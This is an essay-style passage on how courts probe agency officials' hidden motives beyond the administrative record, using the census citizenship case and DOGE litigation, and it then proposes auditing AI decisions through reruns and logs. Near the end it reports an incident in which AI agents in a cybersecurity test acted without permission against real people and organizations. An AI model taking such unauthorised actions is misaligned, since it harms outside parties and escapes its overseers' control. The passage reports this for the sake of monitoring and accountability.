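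### Three ways to go beyond the filed record

Lawyers who want more than the agency has filed may be asking for different things. In the flood case, suppose the inspector sent the official a second, higher estimate of the crop loss, and the agency left it out of the record it gave the court. If the farmer asks for that estimate, this is a request to complete the record. Courts presume that a record is complete, so the farmer needs concrete grounds for believing that a particular document was before the official and is now missing. A reference to the second estimate in another document might be enough. The farmer does not have to prove bad faith, because an agency can leave out a document by mistake.

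The farmer might instead offer an agronomist's explanation of how inspectors estimate losses from photographs. The official never had this background material, but a court may accept it if the judge needs help understanding a technical file or seeing whether the agency overlooked something important. The farmer may not use it to prove that the official reached the wrong answer, since that would turn the review into a new trial.

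That limit is hard to maintain. Brown admitted expert testimony in the Memphis case to help him evaluate the department's expertise. He also let experts argue that better routes existed, reasoning that an obvious alternative missing from the file would cast doubt on the good faith of the investigation. By the end, he acknowledged that it was difficult to separate the facts in the administrative record from those added at the hearing.

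Finally, the farmer might want to ask the official under oath whether a supervisor had ordered staff to refuse every claim in the county. This is extra-record discovery, which Marshall's rules govern. The refusal letter gave a reason at the time, so the farmer must first make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior.

The hardest requests are for internal memos. An official who reads a staff memo has considered it in any ordinary sense, so a challenger can describe a request for it as completing the record. But a candid memo may reveal as much about the official's reasoning as testimony would. If courts treat the memo as part of the record, a challenger can get it without showing bad faith.

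The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many challenges to agencies, has largely closed that route. In *Checkosky v. SEC* (1994), where the Securities and Exchange Commission had disciplined two accountants, Judge Raymond Randolph wrote in a separate opinion that an agency's opinion, like a judge's, speaks for itself. The court found the SEC's explanation unclear and sent the case back for a better one. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), a conservation group challenging a federal fisheries rule asked for internal documents the agency had withheld, or at least a list of them. The court held that deliberative documents are not part of the administrative record unless a challenger shows bad faith or improper behavior, so the agency did not have to list them.

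This strict reading is consistent with *Chenery*. If a court judges only the reasons an agency gave, papers about other reasons are irrelevant, and there is little point in listing them. But this reasoning holds only if the stated reasons are genuine. A challenger who suspects pretext disputes that they are, and under *Oceana* must make the case without the documents most likely to settle it.

### The citizenship question

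In March 2018, Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask everyone about citizenship. The only reason his memo gave was that the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters from district maps that dilute their influence. Courts deciding cases about such maps look at how many voting-age citizens live in an area, and the department thought the existing survey data were too imprecise.

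The Census Bureau opposed the question because it expected some noncitizens not to respond. It recommended using records from other agencies, such as the Social Security Administration. Ross decided to ask the question and use the records. Eighteen states sued, along with several cities and advocacy groups.

The Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) describes how a later memo contradicted the official account. In June 2018 the government filed the administrative record, which included the Justice Department's letter of request and the Bureau's analyses. Shortly afterward, at the Justice Department's urging, it added a memo in which Ross disclosed that he had begun considering the question in early 2017. He had asked the Justice Department whether it would support the question and, if so, request it, so the request that supposedly started the process came after his own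 inquiry.

The challengers argued that the record must be incomplete because it contained so little about those earlier months. They asked the trial judge to order the record completed and to allow discovery beyond it, and he granted both requests at the same hearing. The two sides then agreed to add more than 12,000 pages. The judge later ordered Ross to give a deposition. The Supreme Court blocked it, but other officials did have to testify.

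According to the added documents and the testimony, Ross began work on the question about a week after taking office. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted it but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale." The director first tried to get requests from the Department of Homeland Security and from the office that runs the immigration courts, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. When that failed, he asked staff whether Ross could act without a request. Commerce staff then suggested the Justice Department's civil rights division, which showed no interest until Ross contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the letter the Justice Department eventually sent. The Justice Department then declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

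#### A permissible choice with a contrived reason

Chief Justice John Roberts and four conservative colleagues held that Ross could lawfully add the question and that his choice was reasonable on the evidence. The Bureau would have to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people without the question and 13.8 million with it. It was confident that it could build an accurate model for the larger group, but the model did not exist yet. It also predicted that responses from noncitizen households would fall by 5.1 percent, though it could not rule out other causes for the pattern behind that figure. Congress had given Ross, rather than the Bureau's statisticians, the authority to choose under this uncertainty.

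Justice Stephen Breyer and three liberal colleagues disagreed and would have struck down the decision "whether pretextual or not." They pointed to the Bureau's estimate that 630,000 more households would fail to respond, and to evidence that the question would make the citizenship data less accurate.

Roberts then joined those four to hold that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived." He accepted that a Secretary may arrive with a policy in mind, look for support in other agencies and ask lawyers to find a legal basis for it. He also accepted that a court may not reject a good reason merely because the official had other, unstated reasons, including political ones, and he conceded that no single step in the process was improper. But voting rights enforcement was the only reason Ross gave, and the evidence as a whole did not match it.

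The majority based this conclusion on the duty to explain. Agencies must give reasons so that courts and the public can examine them, but examining invented reasons is pointless. Roberts quoted an earlier judge's line that courts are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free." The Court sent the decision back to the Commerce Department for a better explanation.

The Court's treatment of the discovery order is more awkward. Roberts agreed with the government that the trial judge had acted too early. The challengers had only the original record and Ross's new memo at that point, so the judge should have ordered the government to complete the record and waited. But the 12,000 pages then showed that the Voting Rights Act had played an insignificant role, and this "largely justified" the questioning that had taken place. So the Court considered all of the evidence,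 including the testimony. This was easier because the government did not contest the finding that its record was incomplete and had conceded in the trial court that pretext would be enough to send the decision back.

Even after all this, nobody established why Ross wanted the question. The trial judge found that his reasons, whatever they were, had nothing to do with voting rights, and that the challengers had not proved discriminatory intent. A court can apparently conclude that a stated reason is false without learning the true one, which makes the inquiry less intrusive than the phrase "mental processes" suggests.

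The ruling came on June 27, 2019, and the government had said it needed to finalize the form by the end of that month. It soon announced that it would print the form without the question, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that had filed a brief in the case. The Congressional Research Service (2019) noted that this probably ended the pending lawsuits, but that the decision could still matter for administrative law. Ross had almost no time to try again before the deadline, so it is hard to use the case as evidence of what agencies do after a finding of pretext.

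#### Justice Thomas's dissent

Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, thought the case should have ended once the Court found the choice reasonable. He pointed out that the Supreme Court had never before struck down an agency's decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason. Pretext is not among the Administrative Procedure Act's six grounds for setting aside an agency's decision. He argued that a court must judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave, and that if those reasons are sound, the court has no legal basis for inquiring further.

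Thomas also argued that even if pretext could ever matter, the challengers would have to prove that the stated reason "did not factor at all" in the decision. Otherwise they would have shown only that the official had several reasons, which everyone agrees is lawful. He then offered an innocent explanation for nearly every piece of evidence. The director of policy had approached the immigration agencies because citizenship data would help with immigration too. A senior Justice Department official had drafted the request, and five other lawyers, including the chief of the voting section, had reviewed it. The department had refused to meet the Bureau because the Bureau's staff wanted to talk it out of a request it had already considered. Ross had also changed his plan after hearing the Bureau's advice, which suggested that he was not just going through the motions.

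Thomas continued that when two readings of the evidence are equally plausible, the presumption of regularity requires the court to choose the one in which the agency acted honestly. He accused the majority of relying on suspicion. A judge who distrusted the administration, he wrote, could pin the facts to a corkboard and connect them with string until they looked like a conspiracy. He also found the discovery ruling incoherent. The majority agreed that the trial judge had ordered questioning without the required showing, but excused the mistake because of later documents, without specifying which of them amounted to a strong showing of bad faith.

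Thomas's last argument concerned future cases. Nearly every important decision involves political pressure, reluctant career staff and people who stand to gain from stopping it. His example was the Federal Communications Commission's 2015 order on internet regulation, issued under a Democratic administration. A dissenting commissioner had said the agency changed course only because President Obama told it to, and a report by Republican Senate staff described worried career staff and regular contact with the White House. Thomas thought opponents could have used the majority's test to make a serious case that the order was pretextual. Even failed challenges would subject officials to depositions and delay. He hoped later courts would limit the ruling to its own facts, treating it as "a ticket good for this day and this train only."

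Thomas is right that the majority found no single damning fact, and the majority's discovery ruling lets the results of a search justify the search. But his account of the evidence is less convincing as a whole than item by item. It explains why an official might want citizenship data for immigration policy, but not why he would leave immigration out of his memo and cite only voting rights. The dissent also does not discuss the director's remark about finding the best rationale, which is hard to reconcile with the Secretary already having the stated reason in mind.

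The dissent's test would also be nearly impossible to meet. An official who settles on a decision for one reason and later adopts a second reason can almost always say that the second mattered a little. Thomas acknowledged that the record would rarely, if ever, contain enough evidence to prove otherwise. He considered this appropriate because he thought courts should not consider the question at all.

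### Is the exception circular?

A challenger needs evidence of bad faith to question officials, but questioning them is often the best way to get it. Boyer develops this objection in *Expanding the Administrative Record*. Agencies have an incentive to leave awkward papers out of the record, and officials may never write down the real reason. Even if they do, the Freedom of Information Act may not require the agency to release it. Boyer cites an article finding that the overwhelming majority of courts have refused to use the bad-faith exception.

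One answer is that the law often requires people to have some evidence before they can obtain more. Police need probable cause to search a house, for example, and they can establish it without searching the house first. The exception would be circular only if the initial evidence had to come from the officials' testimony or the agency's private papers. But that evidence can come from public statements, former employees, congressional hearings or contradictions within the record. The Memphis challengers had a former official's remarks to a Senate subcommittee.

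The cases suggest that this answer is correct in principle but depends heavily on luck in practice. In the Diablo Canyon case, the court would not examine the transcripts without a strong showing of bad faith, and it refused to count the transcripts toward that showing. In Memphis, the challengers avoided the bad-faith requirement because Volpe had written no findings. If he had signed two pages saying that he had considered the alternatives and found none prudent, they would have needed a strong showing of bad faith before they could ask whether that statement was true. Volpe had not acted in bad faith, so an honest but false statement could have protected his decision.

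The census challengers used a small inconsistency about dates to get the record completed, then used the completed record to support questioning officials. Each step required more evidence than the last but could supply evidence for the next. This is the best reply to the circularity objection, because completing the record does not require proof of bad faith.

But it worked only because the government volunteered the memo that exposed the inconsistency and then agreed that 12,000 pages of internal deliberations belonged in the record. Under *Oceana*, the government could have argued that those pages were not part of the record. The challengers would then have had Ross's new memo and little else, which the Supreme Court thought was not enough to justify questioning anyone. The same lawsuit might well have failed to uncover the pretext in a court that followed *Oceana* strictly.

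The exception is therefore better at catching officials who hide bad faith carelessly than those who hide it well. Nobody knows how many hide it well, because a successful pretext looks the same in the record as an honest reason. Defenders of a high threshold reply that we would also expect a lack of evidence if most officials were honest, and that lowering the threshold would burden all officials in order to catch a small, unknown number.

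Boyer would have judges look for five preliminary signs of pretext: the political climate, whether the agency is reversing an earlier policy, how far it relies on scientific uncertainty, what Congress told it to do, and its contacts with interest groups. A challenger can often find these without the agency's help, which makes them useful against the circularity problem. But several are also common in honest decisions. Any new administration that keeps a promise to repeal its predecessor's rules would show at least one. Ross relied on scientific uncertainty about response rates, and the Supreme Court found that part of his reasoning sound. These signs could therefore justify questioning officials in a large share of controversial cases, which is close to what Thomas predicted.

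Brown took a more modest approach to the record in Memphis. Before anyone had shown bad faith, he ruled that the challengers were "at the very least entitled" to discovery on whether the file was complete. Which papers existed and who received them are easier to check than an official's memory of his reasons. The government objected even to this, arguing that the court should first see whether it could decide the case on the bare record. That saves time if the file is complete, but if the agency has left something out, the judge may never find out.

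## The case for opening motives to wider inquiry

Suppose the farmer lost 34 percent of the crop, just short of the program's threshold, and the official refused the claim because the farmer is Black. The official paid white neighbors who had lost no more. The refusal letter gives a lawful reason and the file supports it, so the refusal stands under the record rule. But the Constitution forbids the government to treat people differently because of their race, and a court cannot tell from this one farmer's file whether the official did.

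Some critics of the bad-faith exception think it requires too strong a showing of bad faith in every case. Others argue only that courts should not require that showing in a case like this one, where the legality of the decision depends on its motive.

### Proving a purpose

The Supreme Court explained how to prove a discriminatory purpose in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corporation* (1977). A nonprofit developer wanted to build 190 racially integrated townhouses for low- and moderate-income people in a Chicago suburb where the 1970 census had counted 27 Black residents in a population of about 64,000. The village board refused to change the land's single-family zoning. Its reasons were that neighbors had relied on that zoning and that the village normally allowed apartments only as a buffer between houses and commercial land.

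Justice Lewis Powell wrote that a decision's unequal effect on different races is not usually enough to make it unconstitutional. The challenger must prove that race was "a motivating factor," though not necessarily the only or main one. Even then, the government can win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

Powell then listed the kinds of evidence a court can use. It can look at the decision's effect on different groups, the historical background, and the events leading up to the decision. If the village had always zoned the land for apartments and switched to houses on learning of the developer's plans, he wrote, the case would have been very different. A court can also ask whether officials departed from their usual procedure, or whether the factors they normally consider important fail to support the result. It can also read minutes, reports and statements from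 the time.

The developer lost because the village had followed its usual procedure and had zoned the area for houses since 1959. The trial judge had let the developer's lawyers ask board members what information they had, but not why they voted the way they did, and Powell found no fault with that. Citing *Overton Park*, he said members might have to testify about their purpose only in extraordinary cases, and that even then a privilege would often protect them.

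*Arlington Heights* therefore offers less support for questioning officials than one might expect. It mainly gave challengers a way to infer motive from circumstances. But the developer was suing a village in an ordinary civil case and could demand relevant documents from it. A challenger who sues a federal agency usually gets only the administrative record. For the farmer, the best evidence on Powell's list would be the neighbors' files, which the official probably never consulted when refusing this claim.

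Internal memos would help too, but the deliberative process privilege covers many of them. In 1998 the D.C. Circuit held that the privilege does not apply when a lawsuit is aimed at the government's intent. The case, *In re Subpoena Duces Tecum*, arose from a bank failure and involved documents that federal bank regulators wanted to withhold. Courts had developed the privilege for cases in which officials' discussions were a side issue. If the Constitution or a statute makes those discussions the main issue, the privilege would hide what the court has to decide. The judges thought this was obvious for discrimination claims.

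Later that year the same judges clarified that in most challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act, by contrast, an official's actual motive is legally irrelevant unless the challenger shows bad faith or improper behavior. *Oceana* relied on this reasoning to keep deliberative documents out of the record.

Access to an official's memos therefore depends heavily on how a claim is labeled. A farmer who alleges racial discrimination has a good argument for seeing them. A farmer who alleges that the official invented the crop-loss figure to save money can't see them without a strong showing of bad faith. The law has a reason to treat the claims differently, since it forbids officials to act on race but lets them care about money. The distinction is still arbitrary as a way of finding out whether a stated reason is true, because the same memo might settle either claim.

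### Constitutional claims against federal agencies

A challenger who overcomes the privilege still faces the record rule. Section 706 lists constitutional violations among its grounds for setting a decision aside, and it also requires courts to review the "whole record." But people can sue federal officials over constitutional violations without relying on the Act, by invoking the courts' older power to order officials to stop breaking the law. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the record rule governs constitutional claims. Lower courts have split three ways, and *Rationalizing the Administrative Record for Equitable Constitutional Claims* (Currey, 2024) collects their conflicting rulings.

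Some judges apply the Act's rules to every challenge to an agency's action, including constitutional ones. Justice Antonin Scalia took this view in a 1988 dissent, and in 2017 a federal appeals court held that a constitutional claim against the Navy had to be decided on the administrative record unless the challenger showed bad faith. Other judges treat the constitutional claim as independent and allow ordinary discovery. They can point to the majority in the 1988 case, which let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims and expected the trial judge to control the discovery. A third group asks whether the constitutional claim is separate from the claim under the Act. In 2002 an Alabama judge recognized an independent constitutional claim only where it rested on different facts.

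Under the third approach, a claim of racial discrimination alone might allow the farmer to obtain discovery. But if the farmer also argues that the discrimination made the refusal arbitrary, the judge may confine both claims to the record because they rest on the same facts.

Supporters of a uniform rule would limit all these claims to the administrative record but read the bad-faith exception generously, which would still help people with real evidence of a hidden motive. They argue that the Act draws no line between constitutional and other challenges, and that without a uniform rule each trial judge would decide how much evidence to allow. They also worry that interest groups could obstruct routine regulation by adding a constitutional claim to every lawsuit and demanding documents.

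A Wisconsin case from the 1990s suggests what a generous test might look like. Several Chippewa bands asked the Interior Department to let them turn a greyhound track into a casino. The department refused, citing opposition from nearby communities. The bands suspected political influence, and they had evidence of irregularities in the department's procedure and of contacts among rival tribes, lobbyists, legislators and the Secretary's staff. The judge allowed evidence from outside the record because these facts raised a "substantial suspicion" of improper behavior. This test is much easier to meet than the one the judges applied to the Diablo Canyon transcripts. It is also risky, because lobbyists contact officials about most decisions with money at stake, and suspicion is easy to raise.

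Currey argues that courts derived the record rule from the ordinary principle that people may demand only relevant evidence, not from a command in the statute. In a typical challenge, the court judges the agency's stated reasons, so the official's private reasons are irrelevant. The scope of discovery should therefore depend on what each constitutional claim requires the challenger to prove. If someone argues that the president appointed an official improperly, there is no reason to investigate the official's motive for a particular decision, because it makes no difference to the claim. But motive is an element of a claim that an agency adopted a neutral-sounding immigration rule to keep out nonwhite people, and confining the challenger to a record of neutral reasons would in practice decide the case against the challenger.

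This explains the record rule better than the other approaches do, and it shows why courts should treat the farmer's race claim differently from a complaint about arithmetic. It does less to address the worry about routine regulation, because anyone can allege a bad motive. Courts can also limit such claims by dismissing those without plausible supporting facts. The Supreme Court did this in 2020, when it reviewed the decision to end a program protecting immigrants who had arrived as children. The justices struck the decision down as arbitrary but rejected the discrimination claim, because the challengers' allegations did not raise a plausible inference of discrimination. Under this test, the farmer would still need some facts to begin with, but fewer than a strong showing of bad faith requires.

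### Counting judges' complaints

The debate became more urgent in 2025, as judges began to doubt what the government told them. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) sorts such cases since January 2025 into three categories.

| Update | Noncompliance with court orders | Distrust of government information | Arbitrary and capricious conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
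| September 15, 2025 | 16 | over 35 | 52 |
| October 15, 2025 | 20 | over 40 | 58 |
| November 20, 2025 | 26 | over 60 | 68 |

The distrust category had reached 90 by March 2026. Ryan Goodman, who co-wrote the study, gave a later figure of 34 for noncompliance in *The Trump Administration, the Supreme Court, and the Rule of Law*, an interview for Conversations with Bill Kristol. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) updated the study again on October 30, so the current totals are probably higher.

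Not all the categories measure dishonesty, since an honest agency can act arbitrarily by reasoning badly. The distrust category ranges from a judge who called the government's administrative record "a sham" to judges who did not accept an official's account of the legal basis for someone's detention. The November update listed 23 entries under a heading on pretext and retaliation. Several were preliminary injunctions, in which a judge decides only what the challenger will probably prove. Others concerned presidential orders against law firms, where retaliation for protected speech was itself the constitutional violation. Those cases fit the narrower argument about motive better than the broad complaint about the bad-faith exception.

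The study collects judges' findings and criticisms rather than sampling all cases, so it can't show how often the government misleads courts. *Milestone Crossed* (Goodman, 2026) reports that challengers had filed 1,000 cases against administration policies by November 19, 2026. That total gives a sense of scale, but dividing the number of cases in the study's distrust category by it would be a mistake, because the category also includes criminal prosecutions. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank highly critical of the Justice Department, acknowledges that most judges still accept the department's assertions at face value.

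Some judges have nevertheless become more willing to look beyond the record. The Education Department defended a mass layoff as a way to improve efficiency, but officials said publicly that they meant to shut the department down. *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* (Ascher, 2026) reports that a judge relied on this mismatch to order the department to complete its record, add its decision-making materials and submit to limited discovery about the real reason for the layoff.

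Ascher suggests that such evidence has become easier to find because senior officials, including the president, now often state their aims openly while agencies give courts a blander explanation. Officials used to know better than to announce an improper motive. If this explanation is right, the number of successful challenges may be growing only because more officials are careless, and the growth is not evidence that the exception has started to catch careful ones.

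People disagree about whether the loss of trust is bad. Reason's *Courts say the Trump administration is shredding the 'presumption of regularity.'* (2026) argues that the Justice Department never deserved extra trust. On the other side, the conservative law professor Adrian Vermeule criticized the Supreme Court's June ruling in *Trump v. Cook* for endorsing "pretext review" of the president too casually, according to Just Security. The justices' own position is hard to read because they have also repeatedly let the administration's policies take effect while lawsuits continue, despite claims that the government was acting irregularly.

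### The government's argument in the DOGE case

The government explained its objections to this kind of discovery most fully in a dispute over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). President Trump created DOGE in January 2025, with a central office called the U.S. DOGE Service and separate teams inside agencies. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, requested the central office's documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The office replied that the Act did not cover it because it only advised the president. A trial judge ordered the office to produce documents, answer written questions and let CREW depose its head, Amy Gleason, to find out whether it did more than advise.

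On June 6, 2025, the Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the D.C. Circuit (*Order List*, 2025). The justices thought the discovery order went too far in requiring the office to disclose recommendations it had made to other parts of the government. CREW dropped those requests, and the D.C. Circuit allowed the rest. The government filed a new Supreme Court petition, No. 25-1103, in March 2026.

The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* rests on the separation of powers. Its main precedent is a 2004 ruling about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, which recognized the executive branch's interest in "maintaining the autonomy of its office and safeguarding the confidentiality of its communications." The government argues that a judge must first ask whether discovery is necessary, then limit it to precisely identified items and look for alternatives. Letting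 officials claim privilege one document at a time is not enough, it argues, because that process is itself a burden and sets two equal branches on a "collision course." The government adds that a deposition would distract Gleason from advising the president, and that the discovery order would give CREW much of what it requested before any court had decided that the Act applied.

The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026), filed in July, completed the government's case for Supreme Court review. It adds an argument about candor, warning that future advisers "will have to fear having their advice disclosed in litigation." It also cites two appeals courts that blocked compelled testimony by high-ranking officials earlier that year.

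According to the government, CREW responds that the discovery is modest and concerns only past operations. CREW also wants to question Gleason because she gave the court sworn statements about the office's powers. The government answers that those statements mostly summarized the president's executive orders. The two sides disagree about what makes an office an agency. The orders settle the matter and make Gleason's testimony pointless if only the office's formal powers count, but no document the president signed in advance can settle it if the office's actual conduct counts.

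This dispute does not concern the record rule, and neither side has to prove a bad motive to win. The government's argument is strongest for people who advise the president directly. It applies less well to an agency that Congress created and whose decisions Congress told courts to review. The government draws a similar contrast in its brief, where it describes depositions about canceled humanities grants as a lesser intrusion but does not concede that the judge was right to allow them.

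### The Social Security corrections

Critics reply that a record the defendant compiles cannot expose the defendant's bad faith. The American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME), a union, has made that argument against the Social Security Administration. In early 2025 it and other plaintiffs sued over the agency's decision to give its DOGE team access to people's personal records. The agency filed an administrative record, and its leaders swore that the team needed the data to modernize systems and detect fraud. Judge Ellen Hollander restricted the team's access, but the Supreme Court suspended her injunction that June.

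On January 16, 2026, the government told Hollander that some of its earlier statements had been wrong. A team member might have sent personal data to an employee of the central DOGE office. Others had shared data through an outside server, and the agency could not determine what they had shared. The team had also kept some access after Hollander ordered it to stop. A political advocacy group had asked team members to analyze state voter rolls, though the agency had found no evidence that the group received the agency's data.

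AFSCME asked for discovery. In its *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Their Motion to Lift Stay* (2026), the union argued that limiting the case to the existing record would "freeze this inaccurate record" and reward the people who had made it inaccurate. It said that a team member had signed a data-sharing agreement with the advocacy group, which was trying to overturn state election results, and that it could not see how this fitted with modernizing computers or detecting fraud. It also quoted the judge in the Wisconsin casino case, who had said that a court cannot demand conclusive evidence of wrongdoing from people who are still trying to discover its extent.

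On April 10 a federal appeals court canceled the suspended injunction because the union had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm without one. On April 14 Hollander granted the union's request for discovery but gave the government a week to argue against the decision.

The Social Security Administration filed its *Defendants’ Motion to Rescind or Stay Court’s April 14 Order* (2026) on April 21. The government argued that the case was over because the agency no longer had a DOGE team. It also argued that the union had challenged the decision to grant access, not what the team did with the data afterward, and that later misuse could not prove the original decision was unlawful. In response to the concern about bad faith, it said the agency had discovered the problems in its own voluntary review and reported them. If Hollander still wanted discovery, the government asked her to forbid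 depositions and limit the plaintiffs to five requests for documents, five written questions and five requests for admissions.

The voter agreement came within weeks of the decision, and a use that early may be evidence of what the access was for, although an official can also grant access for an honest reason and then see others abuse it. *Arlington Heights* lets courts consider the events before a decision as evidence of motive, and there is no obvious reason to ignore the events just after it.

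The corrections also complicate the critics' argument because they show that a defendant can expose problems in its own record, as the Commerce Department did with its late memo in the census case. But the union didn't get them until January 2026, after the Supreme Court had acted on its request for protection. Agencies will have less reason to look for mistakes if admitting them leads straight to depositions, but if nothing follows, an agency can correct a false statement late and keep what it gained from it. Limited discovery into how the errors happened would reduce both risks, because no one would have to decide yet whether the agency's leaders had lied.

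## The case for auditing AI decisions by outputs and logs

The farmer with a 34 percent loss had little chance of proving discrimination from one file. If a language model had refused the claim, an auditor could rerun the file under a different name to see whether the answer changed, then do the same with a thousand other files. The auditor could then ask what the model would have done on different facts instead of what moved it. This is the main reason to think auditors can use outputs and logs to hold AI decisions to account, even for people who find the record rule too weak for officials.

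Supporters can add that the results are simple counts of approvals and refusals. A judge can follow these counts, and the agency's opponents can check them, without agreeing on what the billions of unlabeled numbers inside a model mean.

### Counting errors across many decisions

An auditor first has to define a mistake. For flood claims, a mistake might be refusing a farmer whose loss met the 35 percent threshold or paying one whose loss did not. The auditor then draws a random sample of past claims, because a sample of appeals alone would leave out farmers who gave up and farmers the model overpaid. Experienced examiners decide the sampled claims themselves, without seeing the model's decisions, and the auditor compares the two sets.

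Suppose the examiners find 200 eligible Black farmers and 200 eligible white farmers in the sample, and the model refused 24 of the Black farmers and 12 of the white farmers. Its overall rate of wrongful refusal is 9 percent, but that average does not show that the rate was 12 percent for Black farmers and 6 percent for white farmers. Caputo would have agencies report results separately for different populations and types of case, and explain any gap between legally protected groups.

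The gap does not show that the model used race, just as the unequal effects in *Arlington Heights* did not show an intent to discriminate. Inspectors may have taken fewer photographs on the Black farmers' land, leaving the model with worse evidence. But the count reveals a problem that no single file could, and the agency has good reason to fix it whatever the cause.

How well this method works depends on the examiners. An auditor who saves money by treating the agency's old decisions as the correct answers will count the model as right when it repeats the agency's mistakes.

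### Changing one fact

An auditor can test whether a fact affects the model's decisions by changing that fact and keeping everything else the same. In a hypothetical audit, the auditor runs each of 1,000 applications twice, first under a name common among white farmers and then under a name common among Black farmers. The decision stays the same for 960 applications. The model approves 30 only under the first name and 10 only under the second.

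If the name had no consistent effect, the 40 changed decisions should split roughly evenly, like 40 coin tosses. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far they are from an even split:

(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

If the name had no effect, a result at least this lopsided would occur in about one in 500 audits (p is about 0.002), so the auditor can be fairly confident that the name matters. The effect is modest. Changing the name reduces approvals by a net 20 per 1,000 applications, or two percentage points.

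Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some decisions might change even if the auditor ran an identical file twice. Random changes should go in both directions about equally, so they are unlikely to explain a split of 30 to 10. But some of the 40 changes may still have been random. To identify which farmers the name affected, the auditor would need to keep the random settings the same or run each version several times.

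The test does not show why the name matters. The model may associate it with race, or with a region where fraud was once common. Or the agency's software may fail to find hyphenated names in the crop database, so that the model sees no yield history for those farmers. More runs can rule out some explanations, but only those the auditor has thought of. For example, if the effect disappears when the auditor supplies the yield history by hand, the failed lookup is the likely cause.

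For some legal purposes, an AI auditor can already get more evidence than a court usually has. Under *Arlington Heights*, the government can defend a decision by showing that it would have made the same one without the improper purpose. A court has to guess whether that is true, because no official made the decision under those conditions. An auditor can test it by running the model under them.

A clean result, such as a 20 to 20 split in the changes, would not rule out that the model inferred race from an address or a letter from a church. Some facts are also hard to change alone. Moving a farm to another county without changing its soil and rainfall may describe a farm that could not exist. An auditor who tests twenty irrelevant details should also expect about one to pass the usual 5 percent significance threshold by chance.

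### Reconstructing events from logs

Reruns work best for a decision made in one step. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a long task with software tools, may take hundreds of actions that each depend on the last. An investigator puts the log in time order, separates what the model received from what it wrote and what it did, and then compares the log with records the model did not produce, such as network traffic. In the flood case, this could show that the model never opened the photographs, or that its query for county yields failed and it refused the claim without that data.

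Outside records can also provide the first sign of trouble. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems during a cybersecurity test. Investigators found that agents had acted without permission against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) by Anthropic, the model's developer.

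Like an administrative record, a search of logs can miss things because someone has to decide what to include. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for similar conduct in the company's own tests. Staff first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from runs in which they believed a model could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents. That scan left out some transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across those transcripts only in August, while gathering material for an outside evaluator. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than any team of people could read. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them, a Claude model reviewed those, and the search found no other case as serious.

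All of this depends on someone keeping a log. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires logs for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. As adopted, the Act requires the developer to build the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works. The developer and the organization using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

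These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a new regulation has postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the regulation to July 8. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into products such as medical devices, the trade association Leaseurope gives a date of August 2, 2028.

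The logging duties may be too weak to hold a particular decision to account. They leave the developer considerable room to decide which events to record, and they do not expressly require logs to include a model's written reasoning. Keeping logs for six months is also short compared with the length of a lawsuit. The stockyards dispute lasted eleven years, and an applicant who takes seven months to find a lawyer may discover that the log has been deleted.

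### Caputo's plan for the courts

American courts would also need a way to use this evidence. Caputo proposes adding a Model and System Dossier to the administrative record whenever an agency relies on an AI system to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would state what the system does and whether a person reviews its output. It would describe the training data, performance test results, and attempts to make the system fail. It would also include a monitoring plan, a history of changes, the names of the responsible officials, and anything the vendor insists on keeping secret. The dossier would be longer for a system that recommends refusing disability benefits than for one that sorts mail. The farmer could challenge a refusal by pointing out, for example, that the agency never tested the model on claims with photographs.

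Caputo would also have agencies monitor the people who are supposed to check the system. If an official never overrules the model, or approves its recommendations faster than anyone could read them, the review is probably not real. Such monitoring offers a way around the tension between the first and last *Morgan* decisions, because the software's time stamps could show, without any testimony, whether an official had opened the files.

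The second part of the plan covers updates. If a new version of the model refuses many more flood claims on the same evidence, the agency has in effect tightened its rule without telling anyone. Caputo's material-model-change trigger would apply when an update substantially changes the approval rate, the factors that drive the results, the effect on particular groups, or the system's basic design. The agency would then have to revise the dossier, give public notice and explain the effects it expects, but it would not need a full rulemaking. Agencies could measure most of these changes by running the old and new versions on the same claims. However, Caputo suggests comparing the models' internal activity to detect a change in the driving factors, so the plan does not rely on outputs alone.

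The third part, "deference to audit," concerns how judges would use the dossier. A court would ask whether the agency had tested, documented and monitored the system to a defined standard and obtained independent verification. If so, the court would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed. Caputo thinks that asking the agency to explain each AI decision in the ordinary way would invite post hoc rationalization, since the agency can give a plausible explanation of an output without knowing what produced it. The auditors might come from inside the agency, from inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, and from a central office for the systems with the greatest impact.

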